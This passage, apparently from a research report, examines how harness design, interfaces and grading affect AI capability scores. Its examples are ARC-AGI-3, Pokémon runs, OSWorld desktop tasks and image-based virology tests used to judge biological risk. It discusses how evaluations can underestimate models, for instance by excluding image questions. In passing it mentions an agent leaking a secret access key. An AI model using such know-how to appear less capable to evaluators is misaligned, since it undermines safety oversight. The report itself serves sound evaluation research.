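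Later Claude models also improved greatly without any announced change to their memory. Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5% in June, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credits better reasoning. It adds that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, since the format had become public, and cites a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less. Under either explanation, the model itself improved, so the harness alone does not explain the earlier models' low scores.

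Rerunning GPT-5.5 with its reasoning retained would directly test the May diagnosis. ARC Prize estimated that retesting six models would cost $40,000, so retesting one should cost much less.

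## Pokémon played with and without help in seeing the map

ARC-AGI-3 gives models unfamiliar games on a text board. In Pokémon, by contrast, a model usually has to interpret screenshots of pixel art, and its training data contains many guides to the games. A player walks around a map of square tiles, trains captured creatures to fight, and wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders before facing a final series of opponents. A person takes about 25 hours to finish the game.

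In 2024 David Hershey of Anthropic began testing Claude models on the 1996 game Pokémon Red. The Information reports that Claude 3 Sonnet couldn't get the game going. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet began streaming its play on Twitch, and other developers soon set up similar streams for Gemini and GPT models. They added aids where a model got stuck and removed some as models improved, so the runs give a rough record of what each generation could not do alone.

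### The aids and the weaknesses they cover

Poor vision was one of the main reasons Claude struggled, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025). Hershey therefore gave it an overlay that helped it interpret the screen and a way to read the game's memory. Over the next year, he and other developers used at least seven kinds of aid:

| Aid | What the harness does | Weakness it covers |
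|---|---|---|
| Game state from memory | Copies facts such as the player's location from the emulator into the prompt | Misreading the screen |
| Walkable-tile overlay | Marks which tiles the player can step on | Mistaking walls for open ground |
| Navigation tool | Walks the player to a tile that the model picks | Failing to find a way around obstacles |
| Notes | Keep text that the model wrote earlier | Forgetting what is no longer in its context |
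| Critic model | Has a second model check the notes or offer hints | Repeating an idea that has failed |
| Zoom | Enlarges part of the screen | Missing small details |
| Stored screenshots | Keep pictures for later comparison | Forgetting what something looked like |

Game state and tile overlays work much like the text grids in the maze tests, since they supply facts and leave most of the planning to the model. A navigation tool does some of the planning, such as finding a way around a pond, and so does a critic that suggests what to try next. Zooming adds no information, so if it helps, the model must have been missing details that were already on the screen.

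One aid may be useless without another. A developer who built a harness in 2025 found that Claude hardly used the navigation tool, partly because it couldn't tell which tile had which coordinates. Printing the coordinates on the screenshot helped. But models sometimes tried to walk through blocked tiles even when they were marked in red.

Harnesses without such aids were rare. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run* (2026) examined nine well-known open-source harnesses. Only one gave the model screenshots alone, and it had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some of the others were presented as relying only on the screen but copied coordinates from the game's memory into every prompt.

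### Why Gemini's win didn't show better planning

In April 2025 TechRadar reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned at most three badges in Pokémon Red, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned all eight in the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished the game in May, after about 406 hours. The two models were getting different help, so these results alone don't show that Gemini was a much better planner.

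*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) compares the two models' harnesses. Both models read the screen poorly, so Gemini gained a significant advantage from more detailed text labels and a text map of its surroundings. Claude arguably had the better navigation tool, but the tool was of little use when Claude didn't know where to go.

To progress in Pokémon, the player has to cut down certain trees that look much like the ordinary ones around them. Gemini's harness found these trees in the game's memory and labelled them, while Claude had to pick them out from the picture and usually couldn't. Gemini also seems to have remembered that the way out of one city was behind such a tree. Its progress past that point is therefore weak evidence that it planned better than Claude.

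The developer of the Gemini run, known as Joel Z, also changed the harness during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions, which didn't always work. When Gemini got lost in a maze, he told it to stay on one floor and solve it, but it left anyway. He credited Gemini's lead to a "better framework". BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes his request that viewers not treat the run as a benchmark.

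*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Gemini model without such help. Its harness allowed written notes but no overlays, navigation tools or facts from the game's memory. Gemini didn't reach the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal, and the best average score over ten games was 0.48%.

Comparing Gemini's 0% on Crystal with its completed game of Blue exaggerates how much the aids helped. The games were different, and VideoGameBench stopped runs that made too little progress, whereas the stream continued for hundreds of hours. But the models clearly had trouble without the aids. In a practice game of ten simple grid mazes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five, while a person using the same interface solved all ten.

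### One harness for every model

Earlier projects counted "steps", "actions" or "turns" without shared definitions, so nobody could properly compare GPT-5's 6,470 steps to finish Pokémon Red with the 35,000 actions Claude 3.7 Sonnet took to complete a small part of it. To allow fair comparisons, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) built a shared harness for Pokémon Emerald in *The PokeAgent Challenge* and timed models up to the first gym badge.

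With the shared harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, and an average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. The game kept running while the models thought, so their times depend on how fast they think as well as how good their decisions are.

The results also show that help with seeing wasn't enough. Karten and colleagues connected general coding agents, such as Claude Code, to the game and gave them the map, the player's team and a navigation tool. The agents still lost track of their progress, although the same underlying models succeeded with the purpose-built harness. That harness added organised memory, a route plan and helper agents that reviewed past actions, so the coding agents probably struggled more with memory and planning than with vision.

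Without a harness, the models made essentially no progress. Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that models needed a harness with modules for perception, memory and planning to progress at all. Within three months, a new model had finished a whole game with far less help.

### What held the Claude models back

People who followed the Claude stream saw failures of vision, memory and planning, often in the same episode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once deleted its notes on a cave after wrongly concluding it had got through. Engadget also reports that one of the model's more promising runs ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a particular character.

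Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, more than in the whole game up to that point. The key it needed was lying on the floor. It often failed to see the key, even though the harness labelled objects of that kind. When it did see the key, it ignored it because it had classed items on the floor as worthless. Better vision would have fixed only part of the problem. In a later building, it spent 112,000 steps failing to work out which switches opened which barriers, and it kept recording wrong conclusions in its notes as facts.

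Claude Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, after about 30,000 steps, a small fraction of what Opus 4.5 had needed. It then stayed there for months. To get through, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and many viewers thought the model couldn't see the switches. It solved the first puzzle by trying the boulder on every tile it could reach.

At least one close observer disagreed, reporting that Opus 4.6 noticed the switch tile looked different but often dismissed it as decoration and pushed the boulder around without first looking for a target. The model once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If this account is right, the failures that seemed perceptual were largely due to poor strategy and lost memory.

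Hershey gave the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, the zoom tool and stored screenshots. The model could see the switches without zooming, and it finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Better vision removed one obstacle, but its planning was still weak. In one puzzle, it knew the switch was to the left but took nearly a day to start pushing the boulder consistently in that direction.

The harness had changed in other ways too. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in one step, which makes its step count look better than those of earlier models. But Hershey had already removed the critic model and some visual hints. Without a run of Opus 4.6 in the new harness, there is no way to know how much of the improvement came from the model.

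### Fable 5 finishes FireRed from screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness, in a run streamed on Twitch.

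Anthropic didn't publish its harness, the cost, or the number of attempts or steps, so Hu built a minimal harness based on the company's public statements. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. After every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the conversation and its screenshots. The game was a Chinese fan translation and ran in real time.

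Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 decisions and $73.50, when the model was heading to the next cave. The result supports Anthropic's claim as far as the first of eight badges, but it comes from only one run. Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of decisions and cost a few thousand dollars at most.

Other new models can also play without visual aids. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had models play Pokémon Blue from screenshots. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 got stuck near the start. Opus 5 was the fastest, but it needed about four times as many frames of game time as the human record.

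These results make it hard to argue that language models need help reading the map, at least in the most famous Pokémon games. They are weaker evidence of how well the models plan, as Hu found from the logs.

### The model wrote down events before they happened

At turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It planned to go north to Viridian City after the battle, collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and take it back to a professor in exchange for a Pokédex. The game had not yet mentioned the parcel, and the shop clerk didn't hand it over until turn 219.

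The model can't have got the parcel's name from the screen, so the name must have come from its training. Later, the model recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. It also used the official English names for people and places throughout, although the screen showed them in Chinese.

Hu had told the model in capital letters not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games. An instruction like that can't remove what a model knows, and full obedience is hard to define, since even recognising a health bar takes prior knowledge. The model checked its expectations against the screen, but it still got its route from memory.

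If a model remembers a walkthrough of Pokémon, finishing the game is much weaker evidence that it could make a long plan of its own. Much of the planning in Pokémon is working out where to go, whom to talk to and which errand opens the next road, and a walkthrough already contains those answers. The model still needs skill to carry out the steps, such as winning battles and finding gaps in ledges.

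Another PokéAgent entry shows how much a ready-made plan can help. A team called Deepest gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a guidebook with instructions for each milestone, along with pictures of the buildings it had to find. The harness's navigation tool used only tiles the model had already seen. The model reached the first badge in about two hours with 649 actions, the fewest actions of any team that finished. Fable 5 recalled much of its plan from training, whereas anyone could read the plan Deepest supplied.

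But recall can't fully explain Fable 5's success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already knew the gym leaders and their order, and later Claude models remembered where some important items were, yet these models struggled even with much more help. Fable 5 must have been better than they were at using what it remembered, probably because it could see where it was. Its memory may also have been more detailed, and Hu's run doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

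Recalled plans still matter to a safety evaluator. If manuals and incident reports describe an attack in detail, it makes little difference whether a model remembers the steps or invents them. But success in a famous game is not evidence that the model could plan a route through an unfamiliar network.

### What happened in less familiar games

Hu went on to test Fable 5 on other Pokémon games with nearly the same harness:

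| Game | How much the model seemed to remember | Decisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | Detailed events and names | 2,000 | First badge after 1,785 decisions |
| Sapphire | The main events and route | 2,000 | First badge after about 1,110, then reached the second gym leader |
| Crystal | General goals | 763 | Never crossed the first road |
| Team Rocket Edition | Almost nothing about this game | 2,000 | Partway through the first mission |

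Hu (2026), in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, found the same kind of recall as in FireRed. At turn 539, before entering a forest, the model predicted the fight and the scene that would take place there. Yet in its notes it called the game Pokémon Ruby, a sister version with different villains, and it never checked which version it was playing.

The model reached the first badge about 700 decisions sooner than in FireRed. Hu attributes this mainly to two small changes to the harness. The prompt no longer specified what to record, and the model wrote battle plans and a town map as well as its current status. The prompt also no longer recommended short button sequences, and the average rose from 3.3 to 4.3 presses per turn. These changes may well have helped, but a single run of a different game can't show by how much.

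Hu argues that the model failed in Crystal because it remembered the region only in outline, but it could easily have failed because of poor vision. Crystal is also a well-known game, and the model knew which town it had to reach. It couldn't find the gaps in a line of ledges that the player can jump down but not climb.

Team Rocket Edition, a modified game that fans released in January 2026, is a better test of unfamiliar territory. It has a new story in which the player joins the villains. Hu reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that Fable 5 made 2,000 decisions, at a cost of $113.44, and got as far as a human would in 40 to 60 minutes. In FireRed, the same number of decisions had covered about two and a half to three hours of human play. The model described itself as "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, and wrote 80% more.

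It still learned the menus, captured creatures, and beat an opponent in a rematch after writing a plan to do so. But it had great trouble navigating. At turn 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, noticed the building and walked on. At turn 1,570, a character sent it there on an errand, but it went back to its starting base instead. Shortly before the run ended, it was still guessing where the building was.

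Hu concludes that the bottleneck is turning screenshots into a map. That is plausible, but the harness also discarded all the old screenshots every 20 turns, so the model could lose track of where the Pokémon Center was unless it had written down the location. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed how badly losing memory can hurt a model's performance, so some of what Hu describes as a poor sense of direction may be due to the harness. The modified game's buildings are also more maze-like than the opening of FireRed, so the difference in progress is an unreliable measure of how much recall helped.

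### Testing planning without the walkthrough

Hu next plans to test models on FireRed with its map rearranged. The pictures and rules would stay the same, but the route a model remembered would be wrong. If a model noticed this and found a new route, that would show it could read the map and plan from it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because remembering a wrong route can hurt a model more than remembering none. Hu has not yet published a result.

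VideoGameBench tries to avoid the problem of recall by including three secret games that developers can't prepare for. In 2025 every model scored 0% on all three, but nearly all the scores on famous games were also 0%, so the comparison couldn't reveal an effect of recall. The comparison would be much more informative with models that can finish FireRed. SpeedrunBench includes Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon that probably appears much less in training data. PokéAgent's shared harness doesn't solve the problem, because Pokémon Emerald is also a famous game.

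Some evidence from other games suggests that models can plan without a memorised walkthrough. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so the model may have known similar cards, but it couldn't have memorised that challenge.

In another part of SpeedrunBench, models wrote out every button press for a level of SuperTux, a less famous game similar to Super Mario, and revised the list up to 200 times. They didn't need to interpret any images. The best attempts were only 18% slower than the human record. With so many retries, this task is very different from finding a way through an unknown town, but unfamiliarity alone evidently didn't prevent good planning.

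Fujinuma and colleagues also found that giving a model a working route can leave it with a slower one than it would find by itself. When they gave seven models a slow route through a level, none shortened it by more than about 12%. Six models also tried the level without a given route. Five of them found routes roughly four to five times faster than their own improved versions of the slow one, and the sixth never reached the goal.

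Fable 5's trouble in Team Rocket Edition could be due to missing knowledge, poor map-reading or lost memory. Three more runs could help separate these causes: one with a written walkthrough, one with an accurate map, and one with stored screenshots. If the map alone let the model complete its errands quickly, the model would already have had most of the planning ability. But Hu has ruled out adding a map because the experiment is meant to test how the model manages without help.

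## Desktop tasks done by screenshot and by command line

Research on ordinary computer work has more often given agents the same tasks through different interfaces, whereas Hu's Pokémon runs changed the game and kept nearly the same interface. Much of this research uses OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew on tutorials, forums and their own experience for tasks such as extracting the subtitles from a video, centring a document's title or deleting Amazon's cookies from a browser. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, for example whether the cookies are gone.

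Xie and colleagues presented the desktop to models in four ways:

- As a screenshot. The model has to work out the coordinates of each click from the picture.
- As an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the elements on the screen. Operating systems provide it for tools such as screen readers.
- As a screenshot and an accessibility tree together.
- As a marked screenshot, with a numbered box around each element. The model names a number instead of giving coordinates.

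In the tree, a Save button might look like this:

```
push-button   Save   (1204, 688)   (86, 34)
```

The first pair of numbers is the button's position and the second is its size. If the position refers to the top-left corner, the centre is at (1247, 705), so a model can work out where to click without seeing the screen. But the full tree can be millions of tokens long, so Xie and colleagues had to filter it heavily. Some programs also barely support the tree.

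An agent can also ignore the screen and work from the command line, typing commands and reading the text output. Researchers later tested this approach.

### Scores by type of input in 2024

| Model | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Both | Marked screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V for images) | 5.3% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
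| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | not tested | 4.4% | 6.7% |

Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks. Providing the accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of OpenAI's models but did not improve Gemini's. Marking the screenshot with boxes around its elements helped most models, though not GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes clutter a busy screen, such as a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells.

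These scores are all so low that small differences between them mean little. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score 8.1%, higher than any model scored from plain screenshots.

### How much blame bad clicks deserve

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described the right steps in the comments of their code and then clicked in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign of "strong planning but weak execution capabilities".

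Bad clicks were probably not the main problem. The accessibility tree gives the position of every element it lists, so it should have prevented many of them, but the best score with the tree was only 12.24%. An attempt can contain a bad click and fail for another reason. For example, an agent asked to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP, a photo editor, lacked the knowledge to pick the right menu and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps.

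The question became more important in July 2025, when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compared progress on nine benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The best models' horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science and maths problems, but 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

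Horizons in both areas were doubling at similar rates, so METR could express the gap as a delay. A factor of 40 to 100 equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling, METR's estimate for software tasks. Safety margins depend on the cause of the delay, because if a poor interface caused all of it, a better one could eliminate that delay of about two years at once.

METR suggested poor tooling as one possible cause and cited the finding about clicks, but it described 75% of the failures as "due to" inaccurate clicks, which is a stronger claim than Xie and colleagues made. METR also pointed to evidence against this explanation. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, agents received the text of the page instead of a picture, so they couldn't misread pixels, yet their time horizons were about as short.

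The size of the gap is uncertain too. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Some of the scores also came from agents that had a second model to help with clicking, so the comparison doesn't show how far behind unaided models were.

### Corrected tasks and a second model to do the clicking

Later that month XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, released a corrected version. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 fixes, which took about ten people two months. Websites had changed or started blocking automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some programs loaded too slowly for the setup to work.

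Many of the faults were in the grading. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and its grading script rejected one of two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them. Other scripts rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the right result but differed from the expected ones. XLANG Lab had also marked changing a code editor's background as impossible, although an agent could do it by installing an extension.

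The corrected benchmark provides better evidence that clicking had held models back. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% when it did its own clicking and had up to 100 steps. With Jedi-7B, a small model that finds where to click, o3 scored 51.0%. With only 15 steps, o3 scored 9.1% alone and 42.4% with Jedi, an even larger relative difference.

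The paired agent couldn't run code or read an accessibility tree, so most of the gain probably came from better clicking. Agent S2.5, another system built around o3, reached 56.0% under the same restrictions. With help, o3 could therefore do more than twice as many of these tasks as it did alone.

### The rise to 86%

Newer models learned to do their own clicking. The scores below come from screenshots alone, with a limit of 100 steps:

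| Model | Date of result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

In 2024, giving agents an accessibility tree more than doubled some scores. Within two years, none of the agents above 50% on the leaderboard used one.

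The longer step limit explains only part of the rise since 2024, when agents had 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks in 15 steps, 58.1% in 50 and 62.9% in 100. Even its 15-step score is several times higher than any score from 2024. Fable 5 also scored well above the human rate of 72.36%, although the people did the original tasks, before XLANG Lab corrected them.

The harness still affected scores in 2026. Anthropic first reported 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, then raised it to 82.8%. Vellum, a software company that cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, attributes the change to a bug fix in the zoom tool and a higher token limit. The benchmark site LLM Stats gives the new limit as 128,000 tokens per turn.

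The two changes eliminated more than a fifth of Opus 4.7's failures without altering the model. Anthropic made them together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from clearer vision and how much from more room to think. The next model, Opus 4.8, scored 83.4%, which is 5.4 points above Opus 4.7's original score but only 0.6 points above its revised one.

### The same tasks from the command line

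Since text had helped so much in 2024, a model that is good at programming might do even better without the screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) tested this on OSWorld-Verified by putting two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, inside the virtual machine and giving them the tasks as written, with no special method for controlling the screen.

| Model | By screenshot | By command line | By command line, after audit |
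|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Auditing the grading added about 18 points to each command-line score. Most of the corrections were probably for tasks that an agent had completed in a way the grading script didn't recognise. People wrote the OSWorld scripts for mouse and keyboard use, and some check which page is open in the browser. An agent that downloads the same page from the command line may find everything it needs without opening it in the browser. The two models gained almost the same amount, which also suggests that the fault was in the tests and not in one agent's habits.

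If every correction turned a fail into a pass, the scripts had wrongly failed GPT-5.5 on 39% of the tasks they marked as failures. That is about twice the rate found for agents that used the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 57 of those agents' recorded failures on OSWorld-Verified and found that ten of the verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases the agent had done the task. In the other two the task itself was broken. One asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery.

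The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 29%. But these errors remained after XLANG Lab made its 300 corrections, so even a carefully repaired benchmark can make agents look less capable than they are.

The audit covered only the command-line scores. If 17.5% of GPT-5.5's screenshot failures were also graded wrongly, its screenshot score would rise to about 82%, and the gap between the two routes would be about 11 points instead of 7. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic's revised screenshot score of 82.8% widens the gap from 9.5 to 14 points. So the command line seems to have been the worse route, though by much less than the original grading suggested.

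### What the audits show about clicking and planning

Dong and colleagues checked 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks, including 57 from OSWorld. Two AI models judged every attempt from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the AI judges disagreed. Overall, 15.3% of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong.

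On WebArena, five of 23 recorded failures were actually successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. The time horizon on WebArena was therefore probably somewhat longer than METR estimated. But scoring errors at this rate are far too small to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap, so WebArena is still good evidence that vision was not the only problem.

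For the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues identified the earliest mistake that made success impossible. Poor planning and failure to check results were more common than execution errors such as clicking the wrong control. This result is not directly comparable with the 2024 finding, which seems to show the opposite, because Xie and colleagues counted every attempt that contained a bad click, even if something else had already gone wrong.

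The audit looked only for successes that scripts had marked as failures. It didn't check recorded successes, so it can't show whether the benchmarks overestimate or underestimate agents on balance.

### Why text is no longer the easier route

In the maze tests, the text grid described everything in the picture, but the command line doesn't describe everything on the screen. It gives the agent a different set of actions, and many desktop programs offer only some of their functions through commands. An agent using the command line loses buttons and menus as well as pictures, so the difference between the screenshot and command-line scores can't be attributed to vision alone.

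To make the comparison fairer, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes on 440 tasks in 18 programs, with the same instructions, starting state and grading. Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents could change things only through a prepared set of commands for each program and were not allowed to write code that edited the files directly.

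| Model | By screen | By prepared commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

Missing commands were the main reason for the low command-line scores. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the grading scripts checked. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing ones, the success rate of the best command-line agent rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the grading scripts to decide what to add, so 69.3% estimates the most that better commands could achieve. An ordinary user would probably get less.

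Zhou and colleagues also sorted 80 failures from each route. Missing or faulty commands caused 94% of the command-line failures. Steps that the agent skipped, did out of order or ended too early caused 61% of the screenshot failures. In the other 39%, the agent couldn't find the right menu or control, or used the wrong one.

A graphical program also shows its user which options exist, gives a new object a standard name and fills in default settings. An agent that creates the same object by command has to supply these details itself, and it can fail by choosing a different name from the one the program would have used.

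The command line has advantages when the result is a structured file. Working by command, GPT-5.5 completed every task in a game-making program and did better than any screen agent on diagrams, image editing and 3D design. A program stores even a diagram as a list of shapes, labels and connections, so an agent can set those values exactly instead of dragging boxes around a screen.

Letting the model write code removes much of the command line's disadvantage. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the source of many of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could combine prepared commands with its own programs. It completed 67.2% of 343 tasks that way, at 141 seconds per task, compared with 73.0% by screen, at 622 seconds per task. The task sets differ, so the 25.2% in Zhou and colleagues' test isn't directly comparable, but the gap between 25.2% and 67.2% is large enough to suggest that restricting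 the model to prepared commands hid a lot of its ability.

On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents on 45 tasks suited to the command line, such as filtering or adding up many items. The screen agents also used smaller open models, while at least one command-line agent used GPT-5.3 Codex. The result shows that some tasks favour text, but not how large the advantage would be if both kinds of agent used the same model.

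Evaluators and attackers can both let a model use screenshots and commands together. A harness from the company Pointer that combined screen control with code raised Sonnet 4.6's score on OSWorld-Verified from 72.1% to 81.5%. The best result Yutori lists, 90.2%, also comes from an agent that could run code. A test that allows only screenshots or only commands may therefore underestimate what a model can do with an ordinary computer.

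### Longer tasks reveal a different weakness

The tasks in OSWorld take people about two minutes on average, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle long projects. In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

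In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a PDF guide, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to charges at a bank and finds the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another AI model, before submitting anything.

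Agents worked from screenshots with a limit of 500 steps, and most could also run code or commands inside the virtual machine. Tasks had an average of 27 checks each, which determined the partial score, and a task counted as complete only if every check passed.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

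These models score around 80% on the older benchmark. Small errors could in principle add up to such a drop. An agent that gets each action right 99.5% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would complete only 20% of tasks that take 318 actions.

However, the agents' action records suggest other causes. The agents generally carried out individual steps well, but they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted results without checking them. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. One agent published a project on GitLab without noticing that it contained a secret access key.

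The agents did worst when they needed information that was not on the current screen. They had trouble inferring unstated facts, keeping track of many items, choosing between conflicting records and updating a plan after a change. A clearer screenshot would not help much with these problems. The problems were harder to see in 2024, when agents that couldn't click the right button rarely got far enough into a task to show whether they would forget a condition given at the start.

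Perception still causes some failures. About 42% of the tasks require precise work with shapes or layouts, such as rebuilding an object in a 3D design program, and GPT-5.5 earned a partial score of only 51.2% on them. The interface still makes some difference too. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could take one action per step and 18.2% when it could take several, but this gap is about five tasks and could be due to chance.

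Also, the remaining weakness may not lie entirely in planning. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent that forgets a condition after 200 steps may have planned well at the start. Better memory might prevent some of these failures, but it would not make an agent check its work or ask a question.

Newer models may already score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released a month after the benchmark, reports that computer use and long projects were among the model's largest improvements over Opus 4.8. The card also has a section on OSWorld 2.0 in place of the OSWorld-Verified section in the Opus 4.8 card.

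## Dangerous-capability tests that depend on reading images

Developers use desktop tasks mostly to measure how useful an agent is. Tests of biological knowledge inform safety decisions more directly. Some of these tests include images, so a model with poor vision could look less dangerous than it is.

### A virology test with 221 pictures

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) among the three public benchmarks that companies use most often to assess biological risk. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, released the test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems in virology experiments and leaves out material SecureBio judged too hazardous.

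According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 included an image and 101 were text-only.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

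These scores are low partly because the grading is strict. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a model classified each of six statements correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the question right only 53% of the time. A model that gets one statement wrong because it misread a detail of the picture receives no more credit than one with no knowledge of the subject.

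Poor vision therefore didn't stop o3 from outscoring most experts, but it could still have hidden some of the model's ability. SecureBio's announcement doesn't show how much, because it gives only a combined score for questions with and without images. That score, 43.8%, means about 141 correct answers. o3 could have solved anywhere from 18% of the questions with images, if it got all 101 text-only questions right, to 64%, if it got none of them right.

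SecureBio later tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and made separate charts of its results on the full test and on the text-only questions. The model scored 52.0% on the full test, higher than any of the human experts, and never refused to answer.

Separate scores for questions with and without images are useful, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much having to read images lowers a model's score, because the two groups contain different questions. Those with images may be harder for reasons unrelated to vision.

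For the newest models, a few points hidden by perception errors may no longer affect the risk classification. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model a score of about 54% without OpenAI's Codex harness. OpenAI already treats the model as having High capability in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Hidden ability matters more for a model that seems to fall just below a capability threshold.

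### How developers score models without the pictures

Some developers use only the text questions from these tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, excludes all tasks with images. Meta gave that model and three others the 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a newer version of the test, which has 279 questions. Reflection AI ran the 107 text-only questions and excluded the other 172. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107 questions.

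| Evaluator | Questions used | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | all 322 | o3 | 43.8% |
| SecureBio | all 322 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% |
| Meta | 101 text-only | Code World Model | 23.8% |
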